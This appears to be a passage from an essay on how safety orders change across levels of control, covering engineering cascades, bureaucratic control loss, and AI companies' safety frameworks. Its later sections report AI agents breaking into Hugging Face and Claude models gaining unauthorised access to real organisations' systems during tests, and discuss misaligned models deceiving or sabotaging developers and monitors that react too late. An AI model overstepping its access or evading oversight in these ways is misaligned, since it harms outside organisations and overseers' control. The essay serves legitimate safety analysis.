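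In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, though one company may account for several (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

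The early steps of Edelman's theory fit this case well. The law was open to interpretation, employers decided whether it applied to them, and an industry grew up to define and sell compliance. There is less evidence that officials then adopted the employers' interpretation. The city revised its rules after public hearings and comments, as CIO Dive reports, but that alone does not show that employers persuaded it. The department's failure to find violations could reflect weak powers rather than agreement with employers, since *Null Compliance* notes that the department had to rely on complaints. The Comptroller's audit also shows that another public body did not accept the results. Edelman's evidence covers more than three decades, so it may be too early to tell.

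### Was it ordinary disobedience?

A sceptic could say that this theory is unnecessary because people were told to do something and didn't do it. The provincial government's representatives made this argument at the Walkerton inquiry, saying that Stan Koebel and the utility were solely responsible for the outbreak. Police arrested Koebel and his brother in 2003.

Some of what happened at Walkerton was disobedience. The brothers knew what the ministry required, did something else and wrote false records to hide it. Stan Koebel also misled health officials when he knew that people were ill. A person can act in bad faith towards a superior while sincerely believing that nobody will get hurt. The inquiry accepted that Stan Koebel had not meant to endanger anyone and did not know that *E. coli* could kill, but it found no excuse for his conduct.

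The word "disobedience" fits the other people at Walkerton much less well. The commissioners neglected water quality because they knew little about it and trusted their manager. The ministry's inspectors measured the chlorine honestly and reported that it was too low. Their superiors chose persuasion over legal orders, a lawful policy that had bad results.

Leveson's account of Milstar contains no sign of bad faith. An engineer mistyped a number, Analex followed a test plan its customers had approved, and the quality staff did what their own plan required. Punishing any of them for disobedience would have been unfair, and it would not have led anyone to test the next tape.

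The New York employers are harder to judge. A company that gives a ranking and an interview equal weight is following the city's rules, even if it chose those weights to avoid an audit. A company that knows the law applies and conceals an unfavourable audit is acting in bad faith. A job applicant can't tell the two apart, and nobody has established how many employers of each kind there are.

Even where there was bad faith, other things could have been different. In 1994, the ministry began to require automatic, continuous chlorine monitors on wells like Well 5, but it had no programme for applying the rule to existing wells and never told the Koebels about it. The inquiry found that such monitors would have prevented the outbreak. They would have done so whatever the brothers believed about chlorine or wrote on their sheets.

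## How changes to an order add up over several levels

When an order passes through several controllers, the changes at each level may build up, or somebody may correct them. The outcome can depend on whether anything measures the result directly, as an automatic chlorine monitor would have done at Walkerton. Engineers know both outcomes from machines in which one controller gives orders to another. Economists and political scientists have often concentrated on the build-up, which they calculate by multiplying what survives at each step. The assumptions behind this calculation often fail in real organisations.

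### Cascade control

Suppose cooling water has to keep a reactor at 80°C. Engineers often use two controllers for this, rather than one that reads the temperature and moves the water valve directly. The outer controller reads the temperature and calculates the water flow the reactor needs. The inner controller takes that figure as its setpoint, reads a flow meter, and moves the valve until the flow matches. This arrangement is called cascade control, and in STAMP terms the inner controller is the outer one's actuator.

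The inner controller can deal with some problems by itself. If the pressure in the water main drops, the controller detects the lower flow and opens the valve further within seconds, before the reactor warms up.

Suppose the inner flow meter reads 10 per cent high. The outer controller orders 50 litres a minute, and the inner controller adjusts the valve until the meter shows 50. The true flow is then 50/1.1, or about 45.5 litres a minute. The inner controller does not detect the error, because its measurement matches the order it received.

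If the outer controller measures the temperature, it detects that the reactor is too warm and keeps raising its demand. When the demand reaches 55, the true flow is 55/1.1, or 50, and the temperature returns to 80°C. The outer controller corrects the error without any information about the faulty meter. If it receives only the inner meter's reading, that reading matches its demand of 50, so it never corrects the shortage. The permits on file at head office in the tank case were feedback of this second kind.

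If the order passed through three inner controllers, each with the same error, the true flow would fall to 50/1.1³, or about 37.6. An outer controller with a thermometer could still correct the combined error if the pump could deliver enough water. The number of levels therefore matters much less when the top level can measure the outcome.

The inner loop also has to be faster than the outer one. Suppose the outer controller checks the temperature every minute and raises the setpoint for water flow whenever the reactor is too warm. If the flow reaches each new setpoint within seconds, the temperature can soon start to respond to the last order. If the flow takes ten minutes, the outer controller orders several more increases before the first has taken full effect. The reactor then gets far too much water, the outer controller lowers the setpoint equally late, and the temperature swings back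 and forth. A common rule of thumb is that the inner loop should respond at least three to five times as fast as the outer one.

Regulators usually act much more slowly than the companies they regulate, which helps to avoid such swings but leaves errors in place for longer. At Walkerton, chlorine levels could stay low for years between inspections.

### Integral windup

An outer controller can keep raising its demand after the inner controller has reached its limit. Suppose engineers have replaced the flow meter, and the pump can deliver at most 60 litres a minute. The outer controller uses integral action, so it keeps adjusting its demand for as long as an error lasts. This is how its demand rose from 50 to 55 without any information about the meter. For every minute that the reactor is 1 degree too warm, the controller raises its demand by 1 litre a minute.

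On a hot afternoon, the flow is at 60 litres a minute and the reactor stays at 82°C for half an hour. The demand climbs by 2 × 30 = 60, to 120 litres a minute, while the flow remains at 60. In the evening the reactor cools to 78°C, and the outer controller reduces its demand by 2 litres a minute every minute. If the temperature stays there, the demand takes 30 minutes to fall back to 60. Until then, the valve remains fully open although the reactor is already too cold. Engineers call this integral windup. A common fix is to have the inner controller signal that it has reached its limit, so that the outer controller stops adding to its demand.

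Managers can make a similar mistake. Suppose a chief inspector's staff can carry out 60 thorough inspections a month. Accidents do not fall, so she raises the target month by month until it reaches 120. Unlike a fully open valve, which cannot respond to further demand, the inspectors can meet the target by halving the time they spend at each site. Pushing people past their limit may therefore change the content of the order. Stringfellow suggests a separate channel through which subordinates can say they lack resources, which would serve the same purpose as the inner controller's signal.

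### Williamson's control loss

People at the top of a large organisation often have no measurement as direct as a thermometer reading. The economist Gordon Tullock compared communication in a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", a children's game in which a message changes as it passes from one player to the next. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he wrote that the error would grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message.

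Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, put more weight on motives. Officials must interpret an order before they pass it down, and Downs expected them to do so in ways that benefit themselves, their section or a policy they care about. He called officials who seek power and prestige "climbers" and those who seek security and convenience "conservers". A climber might turn a safety order into a case for a new department, while a conserver might reduce it to an extra form to fill in. After enough levels, the lowest officials' actions may bear little relation to what the top officials wanted. Downs presented these ideas as hypotheses from a longer theory, without data to test them.

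In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a formula for how much of an order's intent is lost on the way down. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out his argument. Williamson defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-overs, so the fraction of the top level's intentions satisfied at the bottom is *a*ⁿ⁻¹. If *a* is 0.9 and there are five hand-overs, that fraction is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The formula would also apply to AI agents that delegate tasks to one another.

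In this model, the surviving share of the order shrinks exponentially, but the error grows by less at each step. It is 10 per cent after one hand-over, then 19, 27, 34 and 41 per cent after the next four.

Williamson made several assumptions:

- A loss at one level is permanent, and nobody further down makes up for it.
- Every level loses the same share.
- The share does not change over time.
- Superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates.

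He thought some loss would occur even if everyone had the same goals, and more if they did not. He relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories or drawings along a chain. In one, each of 18 people redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Bartlett noted that people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. This supports the idea that losses accumulate unnoticed, although an official with a written order can reread it or ask what it means.

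Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow indefinitely. In a simplified version of his model, every manager supervises ten people. A worker who did exactly what top management wanted would earn the firm $200 a day, and each worker costs $120 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. The daily profit is then the number of workers times ($200 × the surviving share − $120).

| Hand-overs | Workers | Daily profit if *a* = 0.9 | Daily profit if *a* = 0.8 |
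|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $600 | $400 |
| 2 | 100 | $4,200 | $800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $25,800 | −$17,600 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $112,200 | −$380,800 |
| 5 | 100,000 | −$190,200 | −$5,446,400 |

Of these sizes, the firm does best with 10,000 workers if each hand-over preserves 90 per cent of the intent, but with 100 workers if each preserves 80 per cent.

Removing levels may not help. A firm with 1,000 workers and ten people under each manager needs three hand-overs, so if *a* is 0.9, the surviving share is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. With 32 people under each manager, it would need only two. But managers would have less time for each subordinate, and if that lowered *a* to 0.85, the surviving share would be 72 per cent.

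The share of intent that survives is an awkward measure of safety. The firm in the table makes its highest profit when it loses a third of what its leaders want, but a safety constraint has to hold completely. In the tank case, only the timing of the test changed, but that made the director's order useless to the cleaner. For a safety order, the probability that every essential part gets through is often a more useful measure.

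### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A well-known calculation of this kind concerns a federal programme in Oakland, California. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied how the Economic Development Administration, an agency in Washington, tried to carry out the programme. The results were disappointing, and in a passage quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*, a later retrospective, they called the causes of failure "prosaic and everyday". Many participants had to give approvals and clearances, and agreements had to last once made.

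Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each had a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 70 would be 0.95⁷⁰, or about 0.03. The programme would almost certainly fail, even though each agreement was very likely.

The political scientist Bowen replied that officials who meet a refusal can try again. With two independent attempts, an agreement fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of getting all 70 agreements is then 0.9975⁷⁰, or about 0.84.

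| Chance of agreement at each attempt | All 70 succeed, one attempt each | All 70 succeed, up to two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | less than one in a million | 6% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% |

The second attempt may not be independent of the first, since someone who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again. If a second request succeeds only half the time, the overall chance of success in the 95 per cent case drops from 84 to 17 per cent.

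Bowen also advised officials to combine several clearances into one package and to create a bandwagon, in which each agreement makes the next more likely. A bandwagon can have a large effect. If the first participant has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and each agreement halves that chance for the next participant, the programme has about a 90 per cent chance of getting all 70 agreements.

These answers range from 3 to 90 per cent, so the result depends mostly on the assumptions. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined the model and concluded that its probability estimates had no empirical basis. Pressman and Wildavsky's count still shows how many people could have stopped the programme, but the 3 per cent does not measure how often such programmes fail.

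The 70 agreements also differed from 70 levels of command, because many of the participants could not give one another orders and a refusal could openly stop the programme. In a chain of command, a changed order usually continues to the levels below, and the superior may not learn of the change.

### Where the multiplication misleads

Multiplying probabilities this way is correct only if the failures are independent. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) discusses the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant had a scrubber, a flare tower, water spouts, a refrigeration system, alarms and monitoring instruments, and none of them worked during the leak. If each of the six had been out of action a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, all six would have been out together one time in a million.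 But financial and other pressures had weakened several protections at once, by leading to less maintenance, less qualified staff and a decision to switch off the refrigeration to save money.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain of command, because every level has to get the order right. Suppose each of five levels distorts 10 per cent of orders. If the levels distort orders independently, 59 per cent get through intact. If they all distort the same 10 per cent, perhaps because a budget cut makes those orders hard to carry out, 90 per cent get through intact.

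Shared causes also make a second channel less useful. Downs thought top officials needed duplicate channels and ways to bypass intermediate levels, to check how far the official channel distorted information. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer links between superiors and subordinates in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. If two independent chains each deliver 59 per cent of orders intact, at least one correct version arrives 83 per cent of the time. If both chains go wrong on the same orders, the figure remains 59 per cent. Even when one version is right, the recipient has to know which. The Tupolev's crew above Überlingen chose the wrong one.

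Feedback can undo losses that Williamson treated as permanent. An outer controller with a thermometer can compare the temperature with the goal and change its order until the two agree. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend Williamson's assumption. They reject Marris and Mueller's model, in which monitoring lets organisations grow without losing efficiency, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than the original. This is true of copying, but the outer controller doesn't need a faithful copy of its order to reach the valve.

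Reports can lose content on the way up, just as orders do on the way down. If an order passes down through five hand-overs and the report comes back through the same five, and each hand-over preserves the message 90 per cent of the time, both arrive intact in only 35 per cent of cases (0.9¹⁰).

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulate what this could do over time. A boss and a subordinate in their model are honest and cooperative, but every message between them gets slightly garbled. The boss decides what to ask based on what she already knows, so poor information leads to poor questions, which bring back poorer information. In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly. In the other two, it collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. They conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

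That conclusion depends heavily on one modelling choice. In an earlier version of the model, the subordinate's answers worsened in proportion to the questions, and control varied but did not collapse. Control collapsed after van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn made the answers deteriorate faster than the questions. They cite memory experiments to support the change and say that the model proves nothing. The boss also has no independent view of the work, since even her extra information comes from the subordinate. The model is therefore a better guide to organisations whose leaders rely entirely on reports than to those whose leaders can inspect the results.

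A lower level can also improve an order, which the formula cannot represent because *a* is always less than 1. For example, the F-16 staff officers who collected the helicopters' schedules did more for safety than their instructions required. Shattuck found a 53 per cent match at one level, which the formula would reduce to 15 per cent after three, but some of the mismatched decisions may have been better than the commander's.

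### Tracing the changes with HFACS-X

A single percentage also cannot show where an order changed or why. *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Harris and Li, 2010) proposes a method for tracing such changes through an accident. The original system, HFACS, came from US naval aviation and sorts the human causes of an accident into four levels. From the top down, these are organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts (such as overload or poor teamwork), and the unsafe acts themselves. Statistical studies had linked problems at one level with problems at the level below, but HFACS did not explain how one led to the other.

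The extended version, HFACS-X, labels each link with a control flaw from STAMP. The controller may have chosen an inadequate control action, somebody may have executed it inadequately, or feedback may have been poor or missing. Each organisation has its own four-level analysis. An error leaves an organisation through an unsafe act but can enter the next one at any level. In the original HFACS, outside influences always enter at the top. Harris and Li think that assumption suits an air force, which runs its own airfields and trains its own pilots, better than an airline, which depends on many other organisations.

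They apply HFACS-X to the Überlingen collision. The table gives some of the links they identify.

| Problem | Effect | Control flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Skyguide's management tolerated a single controller at night | Supervisors did not enforce the staffing rules | Inadequate control action |
| Supervisors did not enforce the staffing rules | The lone controller became overloaded | Inadequate execution |
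| International and Russian rules on avoiding other aircraft conflicted | The airline's training did not prepare the crew for German airspace | Inadequate control action |
| The controller said the DHL jet was to the Tupolev's right, when it was to the left | The Tupolev's crew became confused about where the other aircraft was | Mainly inadequate execution |
| Telephone lines were out of service during maintenance | Controllers in Karlsruhe could not warn Zurich | Missing feedback |

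The controller gave the wrong position directly to the Tupolev's crew, not through the airline's management or supervisors. The crew had learned the conflicting rules in training. These changes reached the cockpit by separate routes rather than through a single chain of hand-overs, so an analyst who multiplied the losses down the airline's hierarchy would have missed the controller's mistake.

Mendonca's study of the crash of VoePass Flight 2283 in Brazil instead extends HFACS upwards. It adds a fifth level for the state's oversight of aviation, including its regulations, resources and safety surveillance.

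Under HFACS-X, errors leave an organisation through an operator's unsafe act, which does not fit the conflicting rules that came from regulators. Harris and Li also acknowledge that nobody had yet established whether different analysts would assign the same control flaw to the same link. They had tried the method on only one accident, with detailed analyses of two organisations, and did not yet know whether it would work for accidents involving many more.

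## From regulators and leaders to the teams of AI developers

Safety orders for advanced AI models pass through several levels, much as orders for a chemical plant do. A legislature requires the companies that build the models to control certain dangers. Each company then writes a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. Leaders apply the framework to a particular model, and researchers, engineers, testers and contractors carry out their decisions. Outsiders know this control structure mostly from documents that the companies publish about themselves, so there is much less evidence on how orders change inside an AI company than on the Überlingen collision.

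### The levels inside a company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the upper levels of the company's control structure. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

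Each level has to make decisions that the level above left open. The first two rows of the table follow OpenAI's framework, and the others are a simplified sketch.

| Level | What it receives | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company management | A law or code that requires a safety framework | Which dangers to cover, and which safeguards each one needs |
| Safety advisers and leadership | The framework and the test results | Whether a model has reached a threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough |
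| Research and product teams | A decision that a model needs certain safeguards first | Which uses of the model have to wait |
| Security team | A required standard of protection | Who may have access to the model, and with which exceptions |
| Evaluation team | An instruction to test for dangerous capabilities | Which tests to run, and on which version of the model |
| Outside evaluators | A request to test the model | How to set up the tests and the machines they run on |

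Leaders also control their teams indirectly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a delivery company that sets limits for its drivers, and may promise them a bonus for reaching a delivery target, rather than steering their trucks. A bonus for launching a model on time would be the same kind of control action, and it could conflict with a written safety order.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish technical from institutional control of AI. Technical control means being able to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. They argue that companies build the models and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

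### Laws that leave the framework to the company

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law defines an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids companies to make misleading statements about whether they comply.

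The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that both the code and SB 53 refer to losing control of AI, but neither defines this fully enough for consistent oversight.

The company that has to obey the order therefore supplies much of its content. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, says that SB 53 requires developers, at a minimum, to adopt a safety plan of their own choice and be honest about it. Developers write the rules that SB 53 enforces, whereas employers under New York's Local Law 144 largely decide whether that law covers them.

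This arrangement draws on the developers' knowledge of their own models and avoids the delay of writing a detailed government standard. But it gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. A published framework at least gives outsiders a text to compare with what the company does.

### An invented order

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company forbids any release before dangerous-capability tests are complete. She wants to keep a model with unknown dangers from harming anyone outside the company.

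The product team takes "release" to mean the day the model goes on public sale. In early May, it gives forty business customers a trial version, although testing has only just begun.

The evaluation team takes "complete" to mean that every test on its list has produced a score. It tests the version that exists in early May and finishes on 28 May. The researchers keep training the model until 10 June, and nobody repeats the tests.

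For the hacking tests, the company hires a contractor and asks for a "test environment". The contractor sets up machines that are separate from its own office network, but connects them to the internet because some tests need to download software.

The model goes on sale on 15 June. The chief executive receives a report with both dates, and concludes that everyone followed her order.

| Word | What the chief executive meant | What the team took it to mean | Result |
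|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Any use outside the company | Public sale | Forty customers use a model before anyone has finished testing it |
| Complete | Results for the version on sale | A score for every test | Nobody knows what the last weeks of training added |
| Test environment | Machines from which the model can reach nothing else | Machines separate from the contractor's own network | The model can reach strangers' systems during a hacking test |

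The tests were supposed to protect outsiders from an unknown model, but the contractor's setup exposes them to it. Every team still had a sensible reason for what it did. Customer trials reveal faults, a team that repeated every test after every change could delay its model indefinitely, and the contractor needed the downloads.

The chief executive could define her terms more strictly, but if "release" included use by the company's own staff, its engineers could not use the model to help build safeguards. She could also ask each team to explain the order back to her before starting work, as the company commanders did in Shattuck's study.

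Evidence about one version of a product has misled a company and its regulators about another version before. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recount that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations under commercial pressure may carry out risk-management activities for their own sake. The invented evaluation team would be doing this if it cared only about filling in its list of scores.

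An order about release may also come too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a dispute arose over when a safeguard had to be in place, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. In the safety report published with it, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out.

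For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI deployed such a model without these safeguards, and so may have broken SB 53.

OpenAI denied this. In the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

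The framework contains support for both readings:

| Passage | Wider reading: High capability is enough | Narrower reading: the model also needs long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| List of safeguards for High cybersecurity | The requirement has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy | The safeguards respond to the risk described beside them, that a model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could bypass OpenAI's controls |
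| Entry on long-range autonomy | It requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked area | The entry is about long-range autonomy, so it applies only to models that have it |

The wider reading fits the wording of the requirement better. Another entry in the same table, on models that undermine safeguards, refers to a "discovered" capability or tendency. The entry on autonomy does not include that word, which suggests that OpenAI did not need to discover autonomy before the requirement applied.

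The narrower reading fits the stated purpose of the safeguards. The wider reading, that High capability in any area is enough, is awkward because OpenAI was already treating other recent models as High in biology, and those models would have needed a report on misalignment safeguards too. Either OpenAI had been departing from its framework for some time, or it had never understood the entry that way.

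The choice of reading also mattered in practice, because under the wider reading OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report for internal deployment.

Even under the narrower reading, somebody had to judge how autonomous the model was. OpenAI said it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. One result supports OpenAI's conclusion. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them.

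Other evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the company's simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of work. According to Nolan, the Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

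OpenAI responded differently to uncertainty about two of the model's capabilities. It added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability. It also could not reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it did not require the misalignment safeguards, on the grounds that it had no evidence of such autonomy. OpenAI might justify this by pointing to the model's apparently low tendency to misbehave, but it should explain why it was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity.

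It is also unclear whether this was a reinterpretation. OpenAI wrote the framework and was entitled to explain or revise it, but it also had to obey it, and it published its explanation together with the model. The people who drafted the text in April 2025 may have always meant the narrower version and expressed it badly, or the people preparing the release may have changed the order by adopting that version when the requirement became inconvenient. The statement that OpenAI had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous does not show which happened.

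Critics objected to the timing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were clear and that OpenAI should have either admitted departing from its plan or updated it before the release. California's Attorney General, who can seek penalties that may reach millions of dollars, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

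### When the author changes the order

In the same month as the dispute, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

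Anthropic revised the policy rather than reinterpreting it, because it had issued the policy itself and changed it openly. Its researchers are not disobeying anyone if they continue work that the old version would have stopped.

Revising an order openly can still weaken a safety constraint. A team that reinterprets an order may leave its superiors believing that the original limit holds, whereas an open revision lets everyone see that the limit has changed. But the new limit may not be strict enough to prevent a loss.

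SB 53 gives such revisions legal weight. Johnston summarizes the law as allowing a company to change its plan as needed but not to violate it or lie about it. In Edelman's account of employment law, employers' own idea of compliance took decades to influence the courts, but a developer under SB 53 can change the text that the state enforces by adopting a new framework. This helps when the old text is obsolete, but the state may then enforce a weaker promise than before.

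### Hazard analyses of AI companies

Company frameworks describe what should happen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses STPA to examine what might go wrong when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) helps with research inside an AI company. In this scenario, the agent may be untrustworthy, and the loss to prevent is the theft of the company's confidential code.

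Mylius's model has fourteen parts. Most are software, but the others include the developer who uses the agent, a "blue team" that maintains the safeguards, an auditor who inspects suspicious work, and a "red team" that attacks the safeguards before deployment. He left work done before deployment out of his analysis, so the red team plays no part in it. The model has no chief executive, product team or regulator, although he suggests a broader analysis could include senior leaders and regulators.

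One of the control actions is the blue team's order to shut the agent down. Mylius uses STPA's four categories to list how this order could be unsafe or wasteful. The team might not shut the agent down when it sends code outside, might shut it down when nothing has happened, might act too late, or might keep it shut down for too long.

He then asks why the team might act too late. In his scenario, it detects an attempt to steal code but lets the agent continue because the company wants to finish an important research task. He gives four causes:

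- The goal of rapid research conflicts with the security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that extra monitoring will be enough to stop the theft.
- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- The people deciding underestimate the damage from a theft compared with the cost of a delay.

These causes would need different remedies. Better information could correct the belief about monitoring, but it would not give the security staff any authority. Once commercial priorities have overridden the shutdown rule, staff may also expect this to happen again.

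Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. His analysis found several factors that an existing outline of a safety argument for the same scenario did not make explicit, though the outline was not meant to be complete. He does not claim that only STPA could have found these factors. Because he derived them by reasoning about a hypothetical deployment, they show how pressure from research leaders could delay a shutdown, but not how often this happens.

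*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) offers safety practitioners a framework for finding similar causes in systems that contain AI, including causes in governance and organisational structure.

Carlucci and colleagues examined the upper levels more closely. They combined the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public documents into a model of a generic AI company, and checked whether each control loop was complete. They found that companies describe technical controls in some detail but are much less clear about who is responsible for policy. The documents named nobody to carry out four control actions:

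- keeping the policy on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries of them;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work;
- reporting incidents.

The documents named someone who could expand the deployment of a model, but nobody who could reduce it. An engineer who discovered a problem might therefore not know whom to ask for a restriction. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without publishing that they had. Their results combine the public records of several companies, so they do not show that any one company has all these gaps.

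They also used STPA to examine an oversight team's order to stop an AI agent. The order can come too late because the team needs internal approval or a warning is still in a queue. Their account of monitoring matches OpenAI's admission about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe reviewing agents' work after a session ends, when a colleague may already have accepted the agent's code.

The analysis also covers how controls could weaken while everyone is working normally. The safety team and company leaders set policies that affect the developers who use the agent, the agent itself, the people who review its code, and the monitoring. Over several months, managers may grant more exceptions and remove alarms that have never caught anything. If agents also propose twice as many changes while the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets half the attention, even though the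 written rule on review hasn't changed.

Each adjustment may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce safety in the same way, so the controls can weaken together, much as the protections at Bhopal did. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that this happens in practice. Confirming it would require records of exceptions, alarms and review times, which only the developers currently have.

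An analysis can find more when insiders take part. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. A manager at the city commissioned the tool, an outside contractor built it by turning the law into software rules, legal experts check the rules, and caseworkers make the final decisions. The city describes the tool in a public register of algorithms.

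Eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices helped de Troya and colleagues map the system. With their help, the researchers identified hazards they could not have found from the register alone, such as citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study was small and did not include the contractor's developers, but it suggests that analyses of AI companies based only on published documents will miss some hazards.

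### Tests run by contractors

AI developers often ask outside evaluators to test their models, partly because the evaluators have skills the developers lack. The evaluators' choices affect the test's results and its safety. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave the model a web search tool and up to 1,000 steps per challenge. It also turned off the approval requests and the built-in sandbox in OpenAI's programming tool so that the model could work unattended.

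Such settings help show what a model can do, since heavy restrictions might make it appear less capable than it is. But with the tool's own sandbox off, the surrounding environment has to limit what the model can reach, and both organisations need to know who is responsible for those limits. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anything went wrong in these tests.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to systems that real organisations were using. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026),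 the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April.

"Misconfigured" can describe several different faults. These hypothetical examples show where an order to test a model in isolation could change:

| Where the order changes | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | The developer never states that the model must have no internet access | A written requirement |
| In the contractor's interpretation | The contractor takes "isolated" to mean separate from its own network | A list of what the model must not be able to reach |
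| During set-up | An engineer leaves a connection open by mistake | A check of the barrier before each test |
| After set-up | Somebody opens a connection to install software and forgets to close it | Approval for changes, and a repeat of the check |

Only the second fault is a reinterpretation. To identify it, an investigator would need the developer's request, the contractor's plan and the actual settings. It can happen without either side meaning to take a risk. The developer may assume that a specialist contractor has isolated its machines, while the contractor assumes that the developer would have mentioned any special requirement. Similar assumptions before the Milstar launch led everyone to believe that somebody else had tested the load tape.

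Anthropic's transcripts showed the incidents, but the company found them only after another company's disclosure prompted a search. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. If each of the four incidents appeared in a single transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would not have depended on finding the right transcript, and the contractor could have done it before the tests began.

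## From written rules to the behaviour of AI models and agents

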